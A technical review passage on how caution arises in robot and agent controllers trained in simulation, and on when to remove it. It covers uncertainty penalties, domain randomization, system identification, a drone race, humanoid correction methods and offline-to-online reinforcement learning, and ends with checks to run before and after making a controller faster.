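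### Turning disagreement between simulators into a cost

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiments closest to the full test. Every controller had an explicit limit on a safety cost, such as the number of collisions or the time a joint spent near the end of its range. Domain randomization applies such a limit to the average cost over the simulated machines, which can go wrong in two ways.

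As with average reward, good results can offset bad ones. If half of the simulated cars have a cost of 2 and half have a cost of 18, the average meets a limit of 10, but the real car may behave like those with a cost of 18.

All the simulators can also be wrong in the same direction. In a simplified version of an example by As and colleagues, every simulator gives a bold action a 0.6 probability of leading to a rewarding but dangerous place, and a mild action a 0.5 probability. In reality, both probabilities are 0.1 higher. If the designer allows a probability of up to 0.6, training picks the bold action, whose real probability is 0.7. Only the mild action would have stayed within the limit, and no choice of weights on the simulators would have revealed this.

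They prove a bound on how far the real cost can exceed the simulated one:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) × average model error.

The model error is the distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, averaged over the situations the controller visits. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, this error is multiplied by 99L, where L measures how sharply the expected future cost changes with the state, so small errors can add up to a large violation. The controller can reduce this error by staying out of situations where the model is poor.

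Nobody can measure the model error without the real machine, so SPiDR estimates it from disagreement. At every step of training, the program applies the same action in the same state to several randomly drawn versions of the physics. It adds up the variances of the predicted next states to get v(s, a), and charges

c(s, a) + λv(s, a)

in place of the original cost c(s, a). If half of the versions predict a speed of 1.0 m/s after braking and half predict 1.4 m/s, the variance is 0.04, and with λ = 10 the action costs an extra 0.4. The rest of the training stays the same. Eight versions were enough to keep the cost within its limit on the three tasks where the researchers varied the number.

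SPiDR's approach resembles MOPO's penalty for offline learning, but it raises a safety cost instead of lowering the reward, and compares randomized simulators instead of learned models.

The simulated tests included changes that training had left out.

| Task | Held fixed or left out in training, changed in the test |
|---|---|
| Point robot among obstacles | Joint damping, mass |
| Cart swinging up a pole | Pole length |
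| Running quadruped | Torso density, friction, strength of the turning motors |
| Walking humanoid | Friction, strength of the knee motors |
| Two-legged walker | Torso length |
| Race car | Tire forces, detailed motor behavior |

SPiDR kept the cost within its limit on all six tasks. Training on the nominal system and domain randomization were given the same limit, and both exceeded it on all six. The researchers tried wider randomization ranges in one case, extending the race car's throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the car still exceeded the limit under the more realistic physics.

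The results on real machines were similar. Domain randomization met the limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1, while SPiDR met it on both. The race car drove more slowly with SPiDR but scored better, because with domain randomization it often overshot its target. The Go1 followed commands about equally well with either method. Simply training with a stricter limit reduced the race car's violations but did not eliminate them, even with the limit set to zero.

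This is the best available evidence, and it is unfavorable to caution as a by-product. Varying some quantities in training did not make these controllers safe when other quantities changed. SPiDR's controllers were safe, but SPiDR doesn't rely on caution emerging as a by-product, because it uses an explicit penalty on uncertainty, added to an explicit limit on danger.

It is less obvious why a penalty based on known uncertainties should protect against missing tire forces. If every simulated version omits the same effect and they all agree, v is zero however wrong they are. The proof rules this out by assuming that predictions always have some spread and that the real dynamics are close to the simulated mixture. The penalty probably helps the car because forceful driving increases both the disagreement and the importance of the tires. On the cart with a pole, As and colleagues found that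 disagreement generally grew with the size of the action. A hazard that appears during gentle, predictable movement would be a harder test.

The researchers also chose λ through trials on the real robot, starting with a large value and lowering it until the cost came close to the limit. The first trial is safe only if the initial guess is large enough.

### What a network does with unfamiliar inputs

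A controller might also become careful in unfamiliar situations because of how neural networks extrapolate. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as images or text became less like the training data, a network's predictions often drifted toward a constant value, usually close to the best prediction it could have made without seeing the input.

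Each layer of a network multiplies its input by learned weights and adds a learned constant. Unfamiliar inputs match the weights poorly, so the products shrink from layer to layer until the constants dominate the output. Kang and colleagues measured this shrinkage and proved parts of the explanation for a simplified type of network. The pattern held across eight datasets, but not for inputs designed to fool the network.

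Whether the constant is a safe choice depends on what the network is trained to predict. In one task, naming the correct class out of ten earned 1, naming a wrong class lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. As the images became stranger, the predictions of a network trained to predict rewards drifted toward the average reward for each choice, which is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 for any class and 0 for abstaining, so it abstained more often. A network trained to predict the correct class almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct answer in training. The two networks earned similar rewards on familiar images, so ordinary testing would not have distinguished them.

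The penalty for mistakes also matters. If a wrong name lost only 0.1, the average reward for guessing would be 0.01, and the same drift would lead the reward predictor to guess.

Drifting toward the average command is safe for a machine when that command is harmless. If an arm's commands are changes in position that average out to zero, drifting toward the average brings the arm to a stop. A racing car that imitates its recordings would drift toward their average throttle, which is high. If half of the recorded drivers passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average steering command would send the car straight at it. These are inferences, since Kang and colleagues did not test control over many steps.

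The drift may also be too weak to help. In the digit experiment by Mohammedalamen and colleagues, the ordinary learner almost never took the guaranteed reward of 0.25 when it saw clothing. If wrong digits earned nothing, naming a digit would have earned 0.1 on average, so predictions that had drifted all the way to that average would have made the guarantee the better choice. Unfamiliar physics also may not look unfamiliar, since a car's speed and position can be the same on ice as on asphalt until it starts to slide.

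### Treating every first as a possible disaster

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent whose caution extends to hazards nobody listed. The agent starts with a very large set of possible worlds and gives each a probability, which it updates as it observes what happens. At each step, it selects worlds from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, then plans for the worst of them.

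Such an agent would hardly explore, so it also has a mentor, who may be a person or a controller known to be safe. Before acting, the agent samples one plausible world and one plausible model of the mentor, and estimates how well the mentor would do in that world. If the estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor choose the action. It also defers to the mentor whenever its worst-case value is zero.

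The safety proof rests on one kind of imaginary world. For any event that has never happened, there is a world identical to the real one until the event occurs, after which the reward is zero forever. No observation can count against this world before the event. If β is high enough to keep it in the agent's set, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers. The probability that it never causes the event first is at least

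1 − (1 − β)/(cw),

where w is the initial probability of the real world and c is the imaginary world's initial probability divided by w. With w = 0.01 and c = 0.1, the guarantee is 90% for β = 0.9999, while for β = 0.99 the formula guarantees nothing.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. The proofs assume that the agent's candidate models of the world and of the mentor include the true ones, and that observed rewards never fall below some positive minimum. The safety result also requires that a computation of limited complexity can recognize the event, although the designers needn't know how to describe it. The theorem doesn't rule out a disaster caused by the mentor. It also applies to welcome events, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to make a harmless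 improvement either.

Cohen and Hutter's agent is cautious about new hazards because its set of imaginary worlds contains a disastrous version of each. Domain randomization has no such worlds. Its simulated machines differ only in the listed quantities, so an unlisted hazard has no effect on the average. However, Cohen and Hutter's agent can be run only with very simple sets of worlds, and the paper contains theorems but no experiments.

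### Asking for help, in theory and in tests

The later paper *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) makes the setting more concrete. Each step has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the learner tries to maximize the product of these probabilities. Small risks therefore matter, since a 99.9% chance of safety at each step leaves only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. The learner's performance should approach the mentor's while the rate at which it asks for help falls to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to earning reward when some mistakes are permanent. Its guarantee requires a measure of how similar two states are, and it weakens exponentially with the number of state dimensions, of which a walking robot has dozens.

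Experiments have tested simpler rules for when to ask. Kenton and colleagues used a platform game in which the agent can't undo a bad jump into lava in mid-air. Combining five networks did not significantly reduce falls, but after training on ten levels, disagreement among the networks' value estimates helped predict a fall one step ahead. It helped less at ten steps ahead, when a person would have more time to intervene, and less after training on more levels.

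In *When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026), a learner consulted a small language model whenever its uncertainty passed a threshold. On a simulated frozen lake, this did not improve performance on familiar tasks, but the learner performed well on transfer tasks, with a reward of 0.95. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a robot to decide when to ask, using records of which past interventions had helped, and tested it in simulation and with human users. These tests support asking as a practical tool, but they do not check the guarantees in the theorems.

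### Language-model agents

Some researchers now train tool-using language models in deliberately unreliable environments. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) come close to a held-out test in *AgentRobustBench*. They trained a small model on typing errors, duplicate tools and misleading descriptions, then tested it on timeouts and other runtime errors that were absent from training. Failures on those errors fell from 808 to 702, with no significant change in accuracy on clean tasks. The model gave up less and retried more, and failures from wrong tool calls rose from 428 to about 462. This persistence could do harm where a wrong call has lasting effects.

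In *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), agents trained with faulty tools and unclear users did better in both noisy and clean conditions. In one noisy test they made 11.4 tool calls per task, compared with 13.7 after ordinary training, but this may only reflect less wasted effort, not more caution. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) reports that learning to ask good questions on database tasks carried over to software tasks, and vice versa, but its training explicitly rewarded good questions. Neither paper measured caution as a by-product, so the evidence about it comes from controllers.

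## Removing caution to recover performance

When a controller first runs on a real machine, its designers don't know how wrong their model is, and a cautious controller is more likely to survive the early runs. Once the designers have used data from those runs to measure the motors' strength to within a few percent, a controller that still allows for motors 30% weaker than expected loses speed for little added protection.

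In the earlier example of the bend, the best speed was 0.837 with grip anywhere within 30% of nominal. If measurements narrow the range to 10%, the best speed is 0.949, and the car still never crashes. But if the measurements are misleading and the grip still varies by 30%, the faster car crashes on every road with a grip below 0.9, which is a third of them, and its average reward falls to 0.632. Compared with the cautious speed, the faster speed gains 0.112 in reward per bend if the narrower range is right and loses 0.204 if it is wrong. Narrowing the range is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that it is wrong is below about 35%. An added penalty of 1 per crash lowers that limit to 17%, and a penalty of 10 lowers it to 3%.

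### Measuring the real dynamics

System identification means choosing the simulator's physical parameters so that it reproduces the real machine's movements. The designer records the commands and the machine's responses, replays the commands in the simulator, and adjusts the parameters until the simulated responses match the recorded ones. Some quantities can also be measured directly. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) describes test stands that measure a motor's torque, mostly under slow or steady loads, and contrasts them with methods that need only recordings of the robot in motion.

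*Achieving Precise and Reliable Locomotion with Differentiable Simulation-Based System Identification* (2025) used such recordings to fit the motor parameters of a walking robot without torque sensors. With the default parameters, the simulated robot gradually fell over while the real one walked. Fitting the parameters made the simulated robot walk much like the real one. A controller trained with the default parameters could therefore have learned to guard against a weakness the real robot didn't have.

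Ordinary walking may reveal little about some parameters. *Active Embodiment Identification with Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots* (2026) therefore trains a robot to make movements that reveal more about its body, and presents this as a way to reduce the uncertainty that domain randomization leaves.

The first measurements usually recover the most performance. In the bound by Fujinami and colleagues, the performance lost to a wide training distribution is proportional to its variance, so halving the width of a range removes three quarters of the loss. Halving it again removes only another 19% of the original loss. The proof covers only very narrow ranges, but diminishing returns are likely for wider ones too.

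### Narrower ranges in a drone race

*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team from Delft University of Technology won a drone race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 against other autonomous drones and human champions. The drones had to fly two laps through 11 gates, relying on one camera and onboard motion sensors. The team trained several controllers and named each after its fastest time in real flight, so M16's fastest run took between 16 and 17 seconds.

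| Controller | Starting point | Variation in thrust | Variation in top rotor speed | Variation in most other quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M23 | From scratch | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| M22 | M23 | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| M19 | From scratch | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| M18 | From scratch | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| M17 | From scratch | 40% | 33% | 40% |
| M16 | M17 | 15% | 15% | 45% |

M23 was the most reliable, completing 88.4% of its 43 flights, and Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of its failures to development or hardware problems. M16 was the fastest, with a best time of 16.56 seconds.

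M19 trained on almost the same ranges as M23 but was about four seconds faster, so wide ranges alone do not explain why M23 was slow. The team capped M23's reward for progress at 10 m/s to encourage safer flying, while M19 had no effective cap. M23 also had to pass within 20 cm of the center of each simulated gate, although the real opening was 1.5 m across. M19's limit was only slightly looser, so the cap probably explains more of the difference. Much of M23's caution therefore seems to have come from an explicit rule in its reward.

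The change from M17 to M16 is closer to a deliberate removal of caution. Thrust and top rotor speed determine how hard the drone can accelerate, so a controller trained on a wide range of both has to turn cautiously enough for a weak drone. The team reduced the variation in both, and also in linear drag and the motors' response time. But they slightly increased the variation in most other quantities, and made the motors' effects on yaw vary together, which ruled out some lopsided drones. M16 also started every training episode on the ground, was allowed to pass further from the center of most gates, and had a larger penalty for abrupt motor commands. The comparison shows what a winning team did, but because so many things changed at once, it doesn't show how much speed the narrower ranges added.

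The rules of the main event favored speed. Each team had 15 minutes, and only its fastest time counted, so a team that crashed lost only that attempt. M17 won the event, although it completed only five of its seven flights overall. Both crashes happened because the acceleration exceeded the accelerometer's measuring range, and the team then corrected the position estimates for this.

Against the human pilots, the team used M17 in the quarter-final and M16 in the semi-final and final. The fastest human time in any knockout heat was 19.14 seconds, so M23 would have lost to a pilot flying at that pace. But none of the three human opponents recorded a finishing time against the Delft drone, and M16 didn't record one in the final either. A slower drone that finished would have won all three heats, unless the pilots failed because they were chasing a faster one.

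Simulation did not show the added risk of flying faster. In 100 simulated flights per controller, with every parameter varying by 30%, all the controllers succeeded about 90% of the time, and M16 succeeded 94% of the time. Simulated times were close to real ones, but simulated crash rates predicted real crashes less well because the simulator did not accurately model errors in the camera-based position estimates. The team could therefore measure the gain in speed much more reliably than any increase in risk.

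They also kept using their slower, safer controllers. An impact or repair could shift the camera on its flexible mount, so after either they flew the course with one of these networks and used the recorded images to recalibrate the camera.

### Correcting the simulator from recordings

Narrowing a range helps only with errors that the simulator has a parameter for. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, worked with the Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.35 m tall, whose ankle linkage is hard to model in the usual way. They learned a correction from recordings instead:

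1. They trained controllers in simulation to copy agile movements, such as kicks and jumps, from videos of people.
2. They ran these controllers on the real robot and recorded its commands and movements with motion-capture cameras.
3. They replayed the recorded commands in the simulator, where the robot moved differently. A second network learned to adjust each command so that the simulated robot moved as the real one had.
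4. They froze this network and retrained the controllers in the corrected simulator, with the same reward as before.
5. They removed the correction and ran the retrained controllers on the real robot.

If f(s, a) is the simulator's next state after command a in state s, the corrected simulator computes f(s, a + Δ(s, a)), where Δ is the learned adjustment. For example, when the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, Δ weakens the commands, and the controller has to learn to jump with less force. The method can therefore make a controller gentler or more forceful, depending on how the simulator was wrong.

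Gao and colleagues first tested the method by treating two other simulators, IsaacSim and Genesis, as the real world. The table gives the average distance in millimeters between the robot's body parts and their target positions.

| Training | Genesis, easy movements | Genesis, hard movements | IsaacSim, hard movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 140 | 175 | 148 |
| System identification | 127 | 186 | 165 |
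| Learned correction to the robot's state | 168 | 190 | 137 |
| ASAP (learned correction to commands) | 125 | 129 | 129 |

On hard movements, system identification performed worse than no correction. However, the version tested chose among only three values for each quantity, such as 95%, 100% or 105% of the nominal mass, so it could not have found a larger error.

On the real robot, Gao and colleagues compared ASAP only with the uncorrected controller. The error fell from 61 to 50 mm for a kick, and from 159 to 112 mm for a basketball player's celebration that was not among the recordings used to learn the correction. They corrected only the four ankle joints, because a correction for all 23 joints needed more than 400 recorded movements. Collecting the data needed to remove caution can be risky. During recording, the motors overheated and two robots broke.

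The paper says that domain randomization can produce "overly conservative" controllers, citing *Learning Human-to-Humanoid Real-Time Whole-Body Teleoperation* (2024), but its experiments don't test this assumption. Gao and colleagues did not train a controller on wide ranges of physical parameters and measure its speed, jump height or falls. Their uncorrected controller had itself trained with some randomization, including friction from 0.2 to 1.1 and delays of 20 to 40 milliseconds. Their closest test was to retrain the controller with random noise added to its commands. The lowest error was 150 mm according to the text, or 173 mm according to a figure caption, compared with 126 mm for ASAP. As they define it, the noise was never negative, so it pushed every joint target in the same direction and was a poor substitute for randomized physics.

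Early in training, the simulated robot showed a kind of caution with a different cause. It often failed at jumps and learned to stay on the ground, which avoided the penalties for landing badly. The researchers addressed this by tolerating larger errors at first. An episode initially ended only when the robot was 1.5 m away from the target movement, and they gradually reduced this distance to 0.3 m. Narrowing the range of physics would not have addressed this problem.

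*Beyond Domain Randomization* directly compares more of the alternatives on a 19 kg two-legged robot. The robot had to carry 15 kg or walk on a slippery floor with a friction coefficient of 0.25. Both conditions were within the wide training ranges but outside the narrow ones. The results below come from a second simulator.

| Training | Success with payload | Speed error with payload | Success on slippery floor | Speed error on slippery floor |
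|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow ranges | 3% | 1.29 m/s | 54% | 0.52 m/s |
| Wide ranges | 0% | Not reported | 0% | Not reported |
| Wide ranges with RMA | 70% | 0.44 m/s | 95% | 0.28 m/s |
| Identified mass and friction | 96% | 0.32 m/s | 0% | 1.07 m/s |
| Model learned from recordings | 97% | 0.24 m/s | 99% | 0.27 m/s |

The controller trained on wide ranges walked on its knees in a deep crouch, which lowered its center of mass. The researchers counted this as failure because the task required upright walking. The 0% score therefore does not measure how often the robot fell, and the crouch may have protected it well.

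System identification worked for the payload but not for the slippery floor, where it estimated the friction at 0.89. The resulting controller failed in every test segment. The estimate was probably wrong because friction has little effect on a recorded walk until the feet slip. As in the example of the bend, a precise but wrong measurement can be worse than a wide range.

The most successful method replaced the simulator with a neural network trained on simulated data and about 30 minutes of recordings from the target conditions. The recordings came from 20 versions of the controller, because a model trained on data from a single version could be badly overconfident. One such model predicted steady walking for a controller that collapsed immediately in the full simulator.

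The researchers also penalized the controller for entering situations where the model's predictions disagreed with one another. On the slippery floor in the original simulator, the controller succeeded 78% of the time without this penalty, 94% with a moderate one and 60% with one ten times as strong. Some pessimism therefore helped even a method designed to recover performance. On the real robot, the retrained controller succeeded in four of five trials with the payload and all five on oil, while the controller trained on narrow ranges failed every time.

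### Relaxing pessimism once trials are possible

In a controller trained from recordings, caution comes instead from low value estimates for unfamiliar actions. Practice on the real machine can show whether those estimates are too low, but only if the controller tries the actions. It is unlikely to try them while the penalty on unfamiliar actions remains.

Pessimism can also make a good controller worse when online training begins. Suppose the controller's usual action has a true value of 1.0, but offline training has pushed the estimate down to 0.2. The controller then tries another action with a true value of 0.5, and the new data raise that action's estimate to 0.5. The controller switches to the worse action because its estimate is now higher.

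*Cal-QL* (2023) was an early remedy for this problem. It modifies CQL, the offline method described earlier that lowers the values of actions the controller is most likely to take. According to *ANCHOR* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2026), Cal-QL stops lowering an estimate once it falls below a reference value, which the program can calculate from recorded returns. If the reference value in the example is 0.8, the penalty no longer pushes the usual action's estimate down to 0.2, so an action worth 0.5 doesn't replace it.

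Later methods remove more of the pessimism. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) introduced WSRL, which first runs the offline-trained controller unchanged for 5,000 steps. These steps help correct the value estimates, and ordinary online training follows without the recorded data. Using 5,000 recorded steps for the warm-up instead worked less well. PORL (2025) discards the offline value estimates and trains new ones.

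Cho and colleagues tested these methods on six simulated tasks, including guiding a four-legged robot through a maze, operating kitchen appliances and turning a pen with a robot hand. They measured success before online training, the largest drop in success during the first 100,000 steps, and success after 400,000 steps. No method could use the original recordings during online training. The table shows averages over the six tasks.

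| Method | Success at the start | Largest early drop | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL, full pessimism kept | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Cal-QL | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| WSRL | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| PORL | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| ANCHOR | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.96 |

The methods that relaxed pessimism most had higher final success than CQL, but WSRL and PORL first lost most of their initial ability. On a robot in use, such a drop could mean thousands of failed attempts. Keeping full pessimism did not prevent the drop in one kitchen task, where CQL started at 0.70, fell to zero and finished at 0.44.

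ANCHOR separates two kinds of caution, a penalty on value estimates and a penalty for choosing actions that differ from the offline controller's. It removes the first penalty in four of the tasks and keeps a fifth of it in the two kitchen tasks. It reduces the second to zero over 40,000 to 160,000 steps. In the kitchen task where CQL collapsed, ANCHOR's largest drop over the whole run averaged only 0.15, and it finished at 1.0.

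Cho and colleagues also changed one penalty at a time. Keeping the second penalty at full strength kept early training stable but sometimes lowered final success, while removing it from the start made performance collapse early. Removing the penalty on value estimates entirely worsened the early drop in one kitchen task. They chose ANCHOR's settings separately for each task, which probably accounts for some of its lead over the other methods.

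Value estimates can stay low even when the offline method has no explicit pessimism. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests that poor recordings cause this, because their low returns spread backward through the value estimates. In its experiments, estimates carried over from offline training stayed low during online practice, while newly initialized ones rose quickly and were more accurate.

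How much to discard depends on what is worth preserving. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* that online training should protect whichever performs better, the offline controller or the behavior in the recordings. Their predictions about which training choices would work matched the results in 45 of 63 cases and were the opposite of the results in 3. ANCHOR's experiments also suggest this, since staying close to the offline controller helped less when that controller was poor.

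### The case for keeping some caution

A team that removes caution usually sees the benefit before the harm. Suppose a change makes a robot 5% faster, and its speed varies by about 5% from run to run. Sixteen runs with each controller give an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If the same change doubles the crash rate from 1% to 2%, detecting the increase with the same reliability takes about 2,300 runs with each.

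Choosing among several controllers makes the problem worse. If a team flies five controllers five times each, and every controller has a 20% chance of crashing on each flight, there is an 86% chance that at least one will have a clean record. If the team then picks the fastest controller with a clean record, it may be choosing one that was just lucky.

M23 succeeded in 38 of 43 flights, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 95%. M17 succeeded in five of seven, which is too few flights to show that it was less reliable than M23.

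The machine also changes after it is measured. Motors wear, batteries age and repairs move sensors, so a range that was generous in the first week may be too narrow a year later. Wide ranges can also protect against effects that the simulator leaves out, and measuring the listed quantities more accurately doesn't replace that protection. The drifting car, for example, worked in reality only after fully randomized training.

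How much caution to keep depends on how much damage a failure does. In a time trial where only the best lap counts, a crash may matter little. But suppose a delivery robot's crash costs as much as 500 deliveries earn. A change that increases deliveries by 10% is then profitable only if it adds fewer than one crash per 5,000 deliveries. If the original robot almost never crashed, the owner would need about 15,000 crash-free deliveries to be 95% confident that the new controller meets that limit.

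Adaptation during operation may offer a better compromise where the machine can identify its dynamics before a mistake becomes serious.

### Checks before and after removal

Before removing caution, the designer should confirm that the controller is slow because of uncertainty. M23 was slow at least partly because its reward was capped, and Gao and colleagues' simulated robot stayed on the ground because of penalties. Comparing controllers trained with the same reward on different ranges of dynamics will show whether the range affects speed.

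The designer should also test the new measurements on recordings not used in the fit, preferably of different movements, and measure important quantities independently. For the robot on the slippery floor, someone could have dragged a weighted foot across it and divided the pulling force by the weight. The result would have been close to 0.25, making the estimate of 0.89 obviously wrong.

The designer should record the cautious controller's results before changing anything, so that later versions can be compared with it. The results should include speed, failures and safety margins, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle and how often the motors reach their limits. Every run provides data on margins, even if nothing fails. Suppose a drone passes gates with an average clearance of 15 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm. If clearances follow a normal distribution, it has about a 3% chance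 of hitting a gate during two laps of 11 gates. If a faster controller reduces the average clearance to 10 cm with the same standard deviation, the chance rises to about 40%. A few flights would reveal the smaller clearance, perhaps before the first crash. Real clearances may not be normally distributed, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the change.

After retraining, the designer should test the old and new controllers in the same simulated conditions, including the old wide range. Failures in that range show how much protection the change has removed, even if the designer now considers those conditions unlikely. Lee also recommends varying sensor conditions and delays, which matter more at high speed because the machine travels further before it can react. The designer can also test both controllers on hazards left out of training, since the old one may have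 handled some of them only because it was slow.

On the real machine, operators can start the new controller with a speed limit and raise the limit in steps, checking the margins at each step. They should keep the old controller available, with clear rules for switching back to it. Reasonable triggers include a crash, a repair, a new battery and a sustained fall in the margins. The operators can then run the machine with the old controller while they repeat the measurements that justified the faster one.
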